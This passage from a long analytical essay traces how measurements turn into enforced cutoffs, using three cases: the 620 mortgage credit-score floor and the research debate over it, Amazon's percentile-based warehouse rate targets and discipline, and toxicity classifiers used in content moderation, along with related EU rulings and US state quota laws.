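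Fannie Mae introduced a firm minimum score during the mortgage crisis. Mortgage Daily reported the first minimum as 580, and Bubb and Kaufman date it to 2008. In September 2009 Fannie Mae told lenders that it would raise the minimum to 620. According to American Banker's *Pipeline*, the change applied from 1 November to manually underwritten loans and from 12 December to loans that went through Desktop Underwriter. National Mortgage News' *Fannie raises minimum FICO requirement* reported that Fannie Mae made the change because borrowers below 620 were generally nine times as likely as others to become seriously delinquent. This figure compares everyone below 620 with everyone else, so although it is a good reason to be careful with low scores, it cannot show that 620 is a better cutoff than 610 or 630.

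The 620 floor came fourteen years after Freddie Mac's letter. The score and the software were in use for nearly all of that time, so they did not produce the floor by themselves. After heavy losses, Fannie Mae made a separate decision to treat a score below 620 as grounds for refusal rather than as a warning.

### Comparing borrowers one point apart

A cutoff gives economists something close to an experiment. People who score 619 and 620 are almost the same, and which side they land on is largely chance. If defaults change smoothly with the score everywhere else but jump between 619 and 620, differences between the applicants cannot explain the jump, so somebody must be treating them differently. To measure the jump, researchers fit one curve to the data below the cutoff and another to the data above it, then take the gap between the curves at the cutoff. This method, called regression discontinuity,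 can identify a cause only if nothing else that matters changes at the same point.

Keys and colleagues used the 620 credit-score cutoff to study securitisation, in which lenders sell their loans and the buyers bundle them into securities. A lender that expects to sell a loan loses less if the borrower defaults, so it has less reason to check the borrower carefully. Their data covered more than a million securitised subprime home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. They concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little or no proof of income. There were more than twice as many of these loans just above 620 as just below it.

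The loans just above 620 should have been slightly safer than those just below, but they defaulted more. In the final figures, summarised by Keys and colleagues (2009), the excess was 10–25% of an average two-year default rate of 5%, or roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point. They argue that investors preferred loans with scores of 620 or more as a rule of thumb, so lenders could sell those loans more easily and checked them less.

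Whatever caused the jump, the score had become less accurate at exactly the point where people used it as a cutoff, which is a small, local case of counterperformativity. The score ranked borrowers at 620 as marginally safer than borrowers at 619, but among those who received loans, the borrowers at 620 were riskier.

Bubb and Kaufman accept that defaults jump at 620, but they think lenders were following the guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Contracts obliged lenders to do so, and a lender that did not comply risked losing its two biggest customers. If lenders checked applications below 620 more thoroughly, fewer people would get through, and those who did would be better risks. Defaults would then jump at 620 even if lenders sold the same share of loans on both sides. The main data that Keys and colleagues used could not test this, because they contained no unsold loans. Bubb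 and Kaufman used records that did, and found the following:

| Loans | Cutoff | Extra loans just above | Default rate just below | Change in default rate | Change in share securitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, 2003–07 | 620 | 36% | 23.2% | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| The same loans | 660 | 11% | 15.3% | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Too large for them to buy, 2003–07 | 620 | 84% | 31.2% | +3.4 points | +2.0 points |
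| Low-documentation, 2003–07 | 620 | 54% | 22.4% | +7.9 points | −0.9 points |
| All loans, January 2008 to June 2009 | 620 | 45% | 13.4% | +0.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

Default here means falling at least 61 days behind within three years, or within 18 months in the last row. The number of loans and defaults both jump in every row, while the share of loans that lenders sold hardly changes and often falls slightly. The share of low-documentation loans also jumps at 620 and 660, which is more direct evidence about checking because it shows that lenders asked for less paperwork from people above each mark.

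Keys and colleagues disputed the analysis in a reply that circulated in 2010, a shorter version of which appeared in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012). They argued that Bubb and Kaufman had combined two separate markets. In their view, only private investors who bought low-documentation loans followed the 620 rule, and including loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had hidden a jump in securitisation. They still held that securitisation affected how lenders screened these subprime borrowers, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

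Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, answered that the markets overlapped. In their sample of loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy, 18% had at some time passed between one of those companies and a private buyer. The jumps in loan numbers and defaults also appeared among loans the two companies owned, and continued after the private market collapsed in 2008. They also questioned the size of the effect reported in the reply. In one lender's data, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at a score of 620, from over 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12%. Such a small change in sales is unlikely to have nearly doubled defaults.

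Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation of the cutoff, because it fits both the wording of the letters and the loans that private investors never bought. They say the effect of securitisation on lending standards remains an open question, and their results do not show that it was harmless.

They also measured how the step in loan numbers at 620 changed over time. It was about 6% for loans made between 1997 and 2000, grew through the following decade and was largest in 2009–2010. Fannie Mae's new floor may explain part of the final increase, but the step had already reached 45% in data that end six months before Desktop Underwriter applied the floor. This growth suggests that lenders came to treat 620 more strictly as a cutoff, though borrowers may also have contributed to it. Bubb and Kaufman suggest that some waited to apply until their scores reached a threshold.

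### The same score made lending more varied

In Poon's account, the score made lending more rigid but also gave lenders an alternative to refusal. Under the old rulebooks, lenders practised what she calls control by screening, dividing applicants into those who deserved credit and those who did not. Once lenders had a scale, they could also practise control by risk, offering a borrower with a score of 600 a more expensive loan instead of refusing one. Some lenders used hundreds of price levels. First Franklin, a subprime lender, had the slogan "Score it, price it, close it".

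Freddie Mac had wanted the score to pick out good borrowers, and other companies used it to lend to the people Freddie Mac turned away. Sales of new subprime mortgage securities rose from $37 billion in the first quarter of 2003 to $114 billion in the first quarter of 2006. Poon makes a good case that the score helped this market grow by giving lenders, rating agencies and investors a common measure of risk. But she does not estimate how large the market would have been without it, and rising house prices also made risky loans look safer than they were.

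The variety of loans on offer grew even as the cutoffs at 620 and 660 became more firmly established. A borrower with a poor record could now pay more for a loan instead of going without one. Whether the higher price counts as enforcement depends on what it covers. A rate that only makes up for expected losses follows from the risk of the loan. But when two borrowers present the same risk and one pays more because their score is below the cutoff, the cutoff has imposed the extra cost.

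### The case for a fixed rule

A fixed cutoff treats like cases alike and leaves loan officers no discretion to favour anyone. The inconsistent grades and "cleansed" reports in Poon's history show what discretion could lead to. Lending before scores also shows evidence of racial bias. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell et al., 1996) found that, among applications from 1990, lenders refused black and Hispanic applicants about eight percentage points more often than white applicants with similar finances and properties. Most applications had some flaw, so lenders could choose which applicants' flaws to overlook.

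Software appears to have judged mortgage applications better than people did. *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compared Freddie Mac's program with human underwriters. The program predicted defaults more accurately and would have approved more applicants, especially from minority and low-income groups. The data came from Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result.

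Bubb and Kaufman also argue that the cost of checking borrowers can lead to a cutoff. Risk varies smoothly, but a lender either carries out a detailed check or does not. Suppose that a check costs 1% of the loan and catches one in ten of the borrowers who would otherwise default and repay nothing. If a borrower has a 20% chance of defaulting, the check saves 2% of the loan on average, so it is worth making. If the chance is 5%, the check saves only 0.5%, which is less than it costs. The lender should therefore check everybody whose risk is above 10% and nobody below. This creates a cutoff even though people just above and just below it are nearly the same.

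These arguments don't justify a floor at 620. The cost argument supports a cutoff below which lenders look more closely at an application, as in the 1995 letter, and the cutoff would differ between lenders whose checks cost different amounts. The evidence on software supports formulas that weigh many factors together. Under Freddie Mac's formula, a large deposit could make up for a low score, which a floor rules out.

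Consistency also does little for people whom the records misrepresent. Hector Amendola, who runs a group of mortgage lenders, said in National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* that many of his Hispanic customers arrived with hardly any credit history. "It's almost like we penalized them for that," he said. A uniform rule would still misjudge those who reliably pay rent and bills that the bureaus do not record.

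The 620 floor had the advantage that everyone knew where it was, so applicants knew what score to aim for and economists could compare people on either side of it.

### Fannie Mae drops the number

The software's minimum credit score of 620 lasted almost 16 years. In September 2025, Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced that the minimum would no longer apply to loan files that lenders created in the program from 16 November. A "minimum credit risk standard" would replace it, based on the program's own evaluation of the borrower's credit. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) confirmed that the program would determine eligibility from its own analysis of risk factors. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025).

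The change was smaller than it sounds. Fannie Mae had taken FICO scores out of the program's risk calculation in 2000, after a political row about their secrecy, and had used the underlying credit reports since. The 620 floor was a separate test. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates both companies, told National Mortgage News that standards had not become looser. It said the wording had to change because the companies were moving towards accepting more than one credit score. A single minimum is hard to justify when lenders can choose between scores that firms calculate differently.

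For an applicant with a score of 610 and an otherwise strong file, the new rule is less crude than the old one, because the score alone no longer makes the loan ineligible. But the program still has to return a verdict, so Fannie Mae's own assessment must contain a cutoff, and a loan that falls short of it is still ineligible. Fannie Mae publishes a list of the factors that count, but this cutoff is harder to see than the old one because the release notes give no figure for it.

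Sinnock (2026) reports in *BofA* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have since given investors more information by releasing internal metrics, which Bank of America recommends adding to models that predict missed payments. A metric that helps an investor forecast losses may be of little use to an applicant who wants to know how far below the cutoff they fell.

Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter LL-2026-06* (2026) also keeps minimum scores for loans that people underwrite by hand, which must still use the classic FICO score. This reverses the arrangement of the 1990s, when a low score sent an application to a person who could make an exception. Now the fixed minimum applies to the person's decisions but not to the program's.

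Private lenders can keep their own minimums, as The Daily Economy's *Fannie Mae Set to Scrap 620 Credit Score Minimum* points out, but it is unclear how many have kept 620. In August 2026 the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Mortgage Lending Standards Are Too Tight* still called for easier access to mortgages, but lending can be tight for many reasons besides 620. Loan records could show whether lenders have abandoned the number. If they have, the step at 620 should shrink among loans that went through the software after November 2025. A step as large as before would mean that lenders still follow the convention without the rule.

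### When a score counts as a decision

European courts have had to decide who is responsible when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit bureau could argue that Article 22 did not apply to it, because it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

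The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. A bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the bank usually couldn't explain the score and the bureau would have no duty to.

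Such a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. People must also have safeguards, including the right to have a human reconsider the decision if it rests on a contract or consent. The Court did not say how much a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it, so national courts have to judge this from what lenders do.

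EU law does not apply to the mortgage case, but the case shows how the test works. After Freddie Mac's 1995 letter, a FICO score would probably not have counted as a decision, provided that lenders reviewed low-scoring applications on their merits. If a lender refused everyone below 620, the score would have counted as a decision, whatever the guidelines said. Under the ruling, whether a score describes people or decides how they are treated depends on how lenders use it.

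In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025, the Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result could be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A lender with a floor at 620 can easily explain a refusal, because it only has to tell the applicant that their score was 612. If the standard combines many factors, the company would have to work out which changes would have been enough for that particular applicant.

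## Workplace documents, surveys and fieldwork: how measured habits become targets

Many employers keep detailed records of how their staff work, and some use those records to decide how fast staff should work. A warehouse worker can face a speed cutoff every week. Amazon's warehouses are unusually well documented because lawsuits, a Senate inquiry and leaks have made some of the company's internal rules public.

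### What managers report

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a human manager's work. In *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body that studies economic policy, groups the software into tools that instruct, monitor and evaluate workers. Instruction tools draw up schedules and assign tasks. Monitoring tools record data such as working time, speed, location and the tone of emails. Evaluation tools set targets, keep leaderboards, and reward or penalise performance. The tone check in the email example would be a monitoring tool, and a dashboard that ranked teams by their flags would be an evaluation tool. A firm can monitor a habit without asking anyone to change it, so enforcement is more likely to begin with evaluation.

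The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about whether their firms had any of 15 algorithmic management tools. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the full results.

| Share of managers whose firms have | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
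| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

Tools that penalise poor performance were less common (14% across all countries) than tools that reward good performance (23%). Of the managers who used any of the software, 60% thought it improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about it. The most common concern was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%). 27% could not follow the software's logic, and 27% thought it did too little to protect workers' health.

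These figures include many tools that do not use AI, and the OECD's definition covers tools that collect data about workers without analysing it. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported at least ten of the 15 tools, which could mean that American firms buy large software packages or that some managers ticked most of the boxes. Managers also have a reason to think well of decisions they made with the software's help, and their staff might describe the same tools differently. Most importantly for this report, managers who reported a tool for setting targets did not explain where the targets come from. Finding that out requires a company's internal documents.

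### Rate, takt time and time off task

The fullest account of Amazon's measures is the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which the committee's majority staff wrote under Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff conducted 135 interviews and received more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, but only 285 documents from Amazon. Workers who volunteer to speak to an inquiry have probably had worse experiences than most, so the report is most reliable where it draws on Amazon's own records and letters.

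Amazon collects most of its data from the scanners and computers that workers use. The report describes three main measures:

| Measure | What Amazon records | Example from the report | What can follow a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Items or packages handled per hour | 250 small boxes packed per hour | Discipline for the slowest 5% of people doing the same job at the same site |
| Takt time | Average number of seconds between scans | 13 seconds, with toilet breaks and machine faults counting against the average | Questions from a manager, who must audit slow workers |
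| Time off task | Time without activity at the scanner or workstation | 34 minutes in one shift | A written warning, then a final warning, then dismissal |

Amazon has changed how it counts inactivity. In 2020 any gap of more than five minutes between scans counted as time off task. In 2024 the company told the committee that it now first counts "unknown idle time", which builds up once a worker has been inactive for 30 minutes of a shift without a valid reason. Time off task begins only after an hour of unknown idle time.

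Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (published 2023) set out the penalties under the five-minute rule at JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island in New York. A worker who accumulated 30 to 59 minutes of time off task (TOT) received a first written warning. A worker who accumulated an hour or more received a final warning, and one who reached two hours was dismissed. Managers first had to hold a "seek to understand" conversation and deduct time for genuine obstacles, such as a fault in the tracking software.

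That conversation gives managers some discretion, but it begins with a number the worker has to explain. In December 2023 a worker in Washington State had 48 minutes of unknown idle time and told a manager it came from several trips to the toilet. The manager deducted 14 minutes, but the remaining 34 were still over the limit, so the worker received a written warning. Three years earlier an Amazon director had said under oath that managers knew not to discipline people for time spent in the toilet.

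### Targets drawn from past performance

Alexsis Stephens, a human resources director, gave a sworn statement about Amazon's rate targets in a lawsuit brought by workers at JFK8 and others (*Declaration of Alexsis Stephens*, 2020). According to Stephens, the company took workers' rates over the previous five weeks and set the target at the 25th percentile, so three-quarters of workers were already meeting it. Before the pandemic, Amazon usually reset the targets at least once a quarter, and it could do so every week at busy times.

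A second cutoff determined who might face discipline. When a worker's rate fell into the lowest 5%, software drafted a warning that the worker could not see. Managers reviewed these drafts weekly and, according to Stephens, often exempted many of the people named in them.

Other evidence supports this account of the formula. PressProgress's *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan Boxes Faster* describes an internal Amazon wiki that sets expectations at the level "where 75% of associates are performing at or above". The company also told Reuters in 2022 that its goals reflected what most of the team was achieving. Stephens had a reason to make the targets sound moderate in court, but Amazon employees wrote the wiki for their colleagues.

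So Amazon did compute targets from its workers' own past performance, at least in this period. All four links of the chain from description to enforcement are present: the scans are the record, the percentile summarises them, the target and the 5% line are cutoffs, and a warning is a penalty. This doesn't require machine learning, since a spreadsheet can calculate a percentile.

Amazon has denied having quotas. The Senate report quotes a 2022 statement that they were a "misconception" and a 2024 statement that the company had no "fixed quotas". The later statement may be literally true, because the company recalculates its targets every few weeks. But a target is still a quota in the ordinary sense if a worker can lose their job for falling too far behind it.

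A Canadian worker whom PressProgress calls Alex said that often only one or two people were hitting the target. This fits the formula badly, because if three-quarters of the staff had reached the target in the previous five weeks, so few people should almost never be hitting it. Alex may have been exaggerating, the work may have become harder since then, or managers at that site may have been asking for more than the formula required.

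### How such a target can rise by itself

Suppose eight packers handle 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 boxes an hour. Their employer sets the target at the highest pace that at least six of the eight already reach, which is 100. If the two slowest packers speed up to exactly 100, the target will stay at 100 in later resets.

But a packer's pace varies from week to week, so a cautious packer will want a margin. Suppose everybody less than 5 boxes above the target speeds up until they are 5 above it.

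| Reset | Target | Boxes per hour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105, 105, 105, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 |
| 2 | 105 | 110, 110, 110, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 |
| 3 | 110 | 115, 115, 115, 115, 120, 130, 140, 150 |
| 4 | 115 | 120, 120, 120, 120, 120, 130, 140, 150 |

At the fifth reset the target is 120 boxes, although no manager has decided that packers should work faster and orders have not increased. The slowest packer has gone from 80 boxes to 120, and five of the eight now work at the same pace.

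Staff turnover can raise the target even if nobody speeds up. If the firm replaces the packers at 80 and 90 with two who manage 115, the target rises from 100 to 115. If all eight packers instead agreed to slow down to 80, the target would fall to 80 at the next reset. People who expect good work to raise their future targets have a reason to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. But holding back is risky for a single packer, because the others may not join in.

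The 5% line adds a different kind of pressure, because in a warehouse with 200 packers, ten will always be in the slowest 5%, however fast everybody works. An internal document from 2020 eased this pressure by limiting discipline to people in the slowest 5% who also worked at no more than half the expected rate. Nobody in the invented warehouse is that slow. The committee did not know whether Amazon still had this condition in 2024.

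Stephens's statement establishes the formula but does not show whether Amazon's targets rose this way. Alex's trainer said the rate for picking items was 400 an hour, and Alex later heard it was 450. This is weak evidence that they did, since a change in the equipment or the mix of goods could also explain the increase.

### 13,000 disciplinary notices

Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) draws on records that Amazon disclosed after the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects union activity, challenged its firing of Gerald Bryson, a worker at its Staten Island warehouse. A company lawyer wrote that the warehouse had issued more than 13,000 "disciplines" in the year to April 2020. It had about 5,300 employees around that time, or about two and a half notices per employee. Because of staff turnover, the number per person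 who worked there that year was probably lower.

Two other sites had quite different figures. A warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, with about 4,200 workers, issued more than 15,000 notices, or roughly three and a half per worker. One in North Haven, Connecticut, with about 4,800 workers, issued more than 5,000, or roughly one per worker. If the company applied the same policies at both, local managers or conditions must have made a large difference.

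The totals include warnings, suspensions and dismissals for any reason, so they do not show how many people Amazon disciplined for being slow. The company told Reuters that less than a quarter of its feedback was about room for improvement, and that most of this concerned attendance. Reuters could not verify those figures, and they are hard to reconcile with an internal chart in the Senate report. In that chart, write-ups for low productivity are by far the most common kind from the start of 2019 until the pandemic.

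Individual notices show that a small shortfall could lead to a warning. In 2017 a manager warned a New Jersey worker of possible dismissal for slipping to 164 items an hour when the target was about 175, although the worker had beaten the target for weeks. In December 2018 Bryson counted 295 items an hour when he was expected to count 478. He received two more write-ups that month while speeding up to 371. He also received write-ups for counting errors, although he had slowed down earlier to avoid them.

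None of these rates was below half the target, so the condition in the 2020 document would have ruled out all the speed warnings. Either Amazon had relaxed its policy by then or managers were applying a stricter one. Amazon told Reuters that the notices did not reflect its current policies and that some managers had wrongly disciplined people instead of coaching them. In June 2021 it began averaging time off task over a longer period.

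On 18 March 2020, Amazon stopped disciplining workers for low productivity so that they could take time to wash their hands and keep their distance from one another. Software kept recording their rates, and workers could still see whether they were in the bottom 5%. The pause comes close to a comparison of the same measure with and without a penalty, which performativity research usually lacks. An internal team found that managers issued more write-ups for behaviour, attendance and safety during the pause. Some of the pressure to discipline people may have come from the managers' own situation rather than from the rate. The increase may also have come from the pandemic, which brought new safety rules to break. By October, Amazon had restored part of the process. It told the Los Angeles Times that less than 5% of employees on average might receive coaching (*Amazon workers say Prime Day rush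 breaks COVID safety vows*, 2020).

### How workers and supervisors respond

In *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a research review, Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin argue that employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and that workers resist. Some ignore the software's recommendations or manipulate the data it collects, while others organise or go to court.

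Some Amazon workers have responded to the company's monitoring by tracking their own time. The Senate committee spoke to one who ran a timer on a watch and another who carried a notebook, so that they could account for their time if a manager questioned it. Many workstations also have games that progress as the worker speeds up. Amazon told supervisors through its internal software that players became 20% more productive over time, but Alex said that people mostly left the games on the start screen.

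Fast workers can also move to jobs where the software does not measure their speed. According to a labour-board judge's decision about Amazon's LAS-7 site, published by NLRB Research, the company cannot track some tasks, such as driving a forklift, and generally gives them to people who have done well at work it can track.

Supervisors can relax a target or add to the pressure. As long as managers often cancelled draft warnings, the 5% line was not a strict rule. But other managers told the Senate committee that they had to audit the slowest workers on every shift, and that their own bosses judged them by the results. Being judged this way gives a supervisor less freedom to overlook a worker's shortfall. One manager was uncomfortable about having to push somebody who might just be having a bad day.

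People respond differently when they cannot tell what the software rewards. For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman spent more than three years studying freelancers on an online labour platform that rated them with a secret formula. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited their activity on the platform. Their response depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their scores had recently dropped. A hidden standard can make people cautious without making them behave alike, because they don't know what it requires.

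Lindsey Cameron found less conflict in a seven-year study of ride-hailing drivers, *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024). Some drivers followed the app's prompts and others tried to game them, but both groups tended to see themselves as skilled people making their own choices. They may come to treat the app's measures as a normal part of the job. But drivers and freelancers can usually decide when to log in, so these findings may not apply to someone on a ten-hour warehouse shift.

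### Is a target just an order from the boss?

Employers set quotas long before they had software. A manager may demand 300 boxes an hour because the lorries leave at six, however many the staff have handled in the past. This target is an ordinary command, not a description of existing practice that has turned into a rule.

Parts of Amazon's system fit this description. The limits of 30, 60 and 120 minutes for time off task are round numbers that apply to everybody, and the guidance doesn't connect them to how long workers usually pause. In manufacturing, "takt time" means the pace needed to meet customer demand, but at Amazon it now measures the gap between scans. Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers* reports, from documents obtained by The Verge, that the company set productivity goals using metrics such as customer demand and location. In the Senate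 report, three of the four workers who described packing with one type of heat-sealing machine gave the expected rate as exactly 600 an hour. A percentile would rarely be such a round number unless somebody had rounded it.

With the same orders and equipment, a slower workforce would have had a lower target under the formula Stephens described, but not if the target came from the lorry timetable. A firm's records could show which kind of target it used if they included past targets, workers' rates and order volumes. When orders surge before Christmas, a target based on demand should rise before workers speed up, whereas one based on past performance should rise only afterwards. New machinery is less informative because it could raise both kinds of target at once.

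Amazon's rate targets pass this test for the period Stephens described, but the time-off-task limits do not. Stephens mentions "business need" as a reason to reset rates more often, not as part of the formula used to calculate them. The evidence is less clear for the rates workers reported in 2023.

Even a target drawn from past performance is partly a command. Someone at Amazon chose the 25th percentile, the five-week window and the 5% line, just as Freddie Mac chose its credit cutoffs. The source of the target still matters to workers, because if it comes from the timetable rather than from past performance, working faster this month will not make next month's target harder to reach.

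### Quota laws and the EU's platform directive

Seven US states now have laws on warehouse quotas. California passed the first in 2021. New York and Minnesota followed in 2023, Washington in 2024 and Oregon in January 2025, according to Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*. Connecticut's law, the sixth according to National Law Review's *Quota Control* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026. Rhode Island's is the newest, according to a later Littler article.

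These laws rely heavily on disclosure. Connecticut requires large warehouse employers to describe each quota in writing and state what may happen to workers who miss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs Bill Limiting Warehouse Worker Quotas* (2026). Rhode Island also requires a written description, as 94HJY reports in *Governor McKee Ceremonially Signs Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026). Workers can check a warning against a written quota. But a worker who knows the target is 250 boxes an hour may still not know that it was based on their colleagues' speed over the past five weeks.

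Whether a quota law applies also depends on what counts as a quota, especially when an employer ranks its workers instead of giving them a fixed number. Connecticut's law covers four types of work standard, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Attention Connecticut Warehouse Employers*. The states can enforce their laws with fines, and California fined Amazon nearly $6 million in June 2024, according to the Senate report. On 30 September 2026, California's governor announced further worker protections addressing workplace surveillance and job losses from AI, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026).

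The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further but covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, so it would not help an Amazon warehouse employee. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Workers can also contest significant decisions and have a person review them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

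An Italian case shows why a right to human review matters. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work. The system made no exception for good reasons, such as illness or a strike. Human review is not a complete remedy, however, since a manager reviewed the Washington worker's trips to the toilet and still issued the warning.

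Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*): Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Existing law already covers some of the same practices. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

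## Content moderation: how a community's sense of acceptable speech becomes a filter

Amazon computed its speed targets from what workers had done, whereas social media platforms train their filters on people's opinions of what others have written. These opinions include disapproval, which the email assistant's data lacked, but the people who give them may not belong to the community whose posts the filter will screen.

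### From a rating to a deleted comment

To build a toxicity classifier, a company shows people sample comments and asks whether each one is offensive, abusive or likely to drive others out of a discussion. Their answers become labels. A machine-learning program learns which wordings tend to receive which labels, then scores each new comment, usually between 0 and 1.

The platform decides what to do with the score. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes how Facebook enforced its policy on violence and incitement. If a comment scored above one cutoff, Facebook hid it from everybody who had not chosen to view all comments. If it scored above a higher cutoff, Facebook deleted it and warned the author. Authors who had recently broken the rules also could not post for a day.

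Context can disappear at every step. Raters often see only the text, and Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, cite research in which "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" was neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone. If three of five raters call a comment offensive, the training data may record it simply as offensive, with no record that two raters disagreed. Sometimes the words alone don't show whether a message is harmful. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, imagine a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult stranger or from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

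A cutoff for deleting comments removes exceptions that the ratings had preserved. Suppose that 1,000 training comments contain a word that outsiders use as an insult and members of a group use affectionately, and that raters label 900 of them offensive. A classifier that looks only at this word will score every comment containing it at 0.9. If the platform deletes everything above 0.8, it will delete every comment containing the word, including the affectionate ones. Real classifiers also use the surrounding words, but this helps only if the training data contain enough affectionate uses to learn from.

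### African American English and later audits

The best-known evidence that filters misread local custom is a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled toxic in widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. Raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Part of the disparity therefore came from the labels used to train the classifiers.

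Sabadin and colleagues review the studies that followed. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets in 2019 and found a similar racial bias in all five. In 2022 Sap and colleagues showed that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to label African American English toxic and less likely to label anti-Black language toxic. In 2021 another group ran a widely used toxicity scorer on the tweets of prominent American drag queens. Many of the accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because the scorer treated friendly mock insults as real ones.

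HateCheck, a test suite published in 2021, helps explain such errors. It contains pairs of sentences that use the same word for different purposes, such as an insult containing "queer" and the sentence "We fought hard for queer rights." Four systems, two of them commercial, correctly allowed only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing. The HateCheck paper suggests that the systems' training data contained many examples of friendly swearing but few of reclaimed slurs. If so, the errors depend less on whether raters disapprove of a word than on whether the training data includes examples of its acceptable uses.

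In a more recent audit, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual models, in eleven languages. They compared how accurately each system and individual native speakers could separate harmful messages from harmless lookalikes. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

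This audit compares languages rather than dialects of English, so it cannot show whether the 2019 disparity has shrunk. It also shows why counting wrongful removals is not enough. A system that flags almost nothing in a language will wrongly remove little, so speakers of that language will seem well treated even though they get almost no protection from abuse.

### How people respond to a filter

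Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Facebook's cutoffs to measure how moderation changes behaviour. They compared comments just above and just below each cutoff, as the economists had compared borrowers on either side of a credit score. Their data covered 412 million public comments by American adults in the summer of 2022. One of the three researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner.

People whose comments fell just short of deletion, and who had no recent violations, wrote about 13 comments in the following week. Deletion reduced that number by about 4.6. It also roughly halved the number of their later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, from an average of 0.23 to about 0.11. After four weeks, the effect on how much people wrote was no longer distinguishable from zero, but Facebook still hid or deleted fewer of their comments. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, other participants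 also broke the rules less often after a deletion.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on any of these measures, though a hidden comment still reaches fewer people. Deletion came with a warning and sometimes a suspension, whereas an author might never notice that a comment was hidden.

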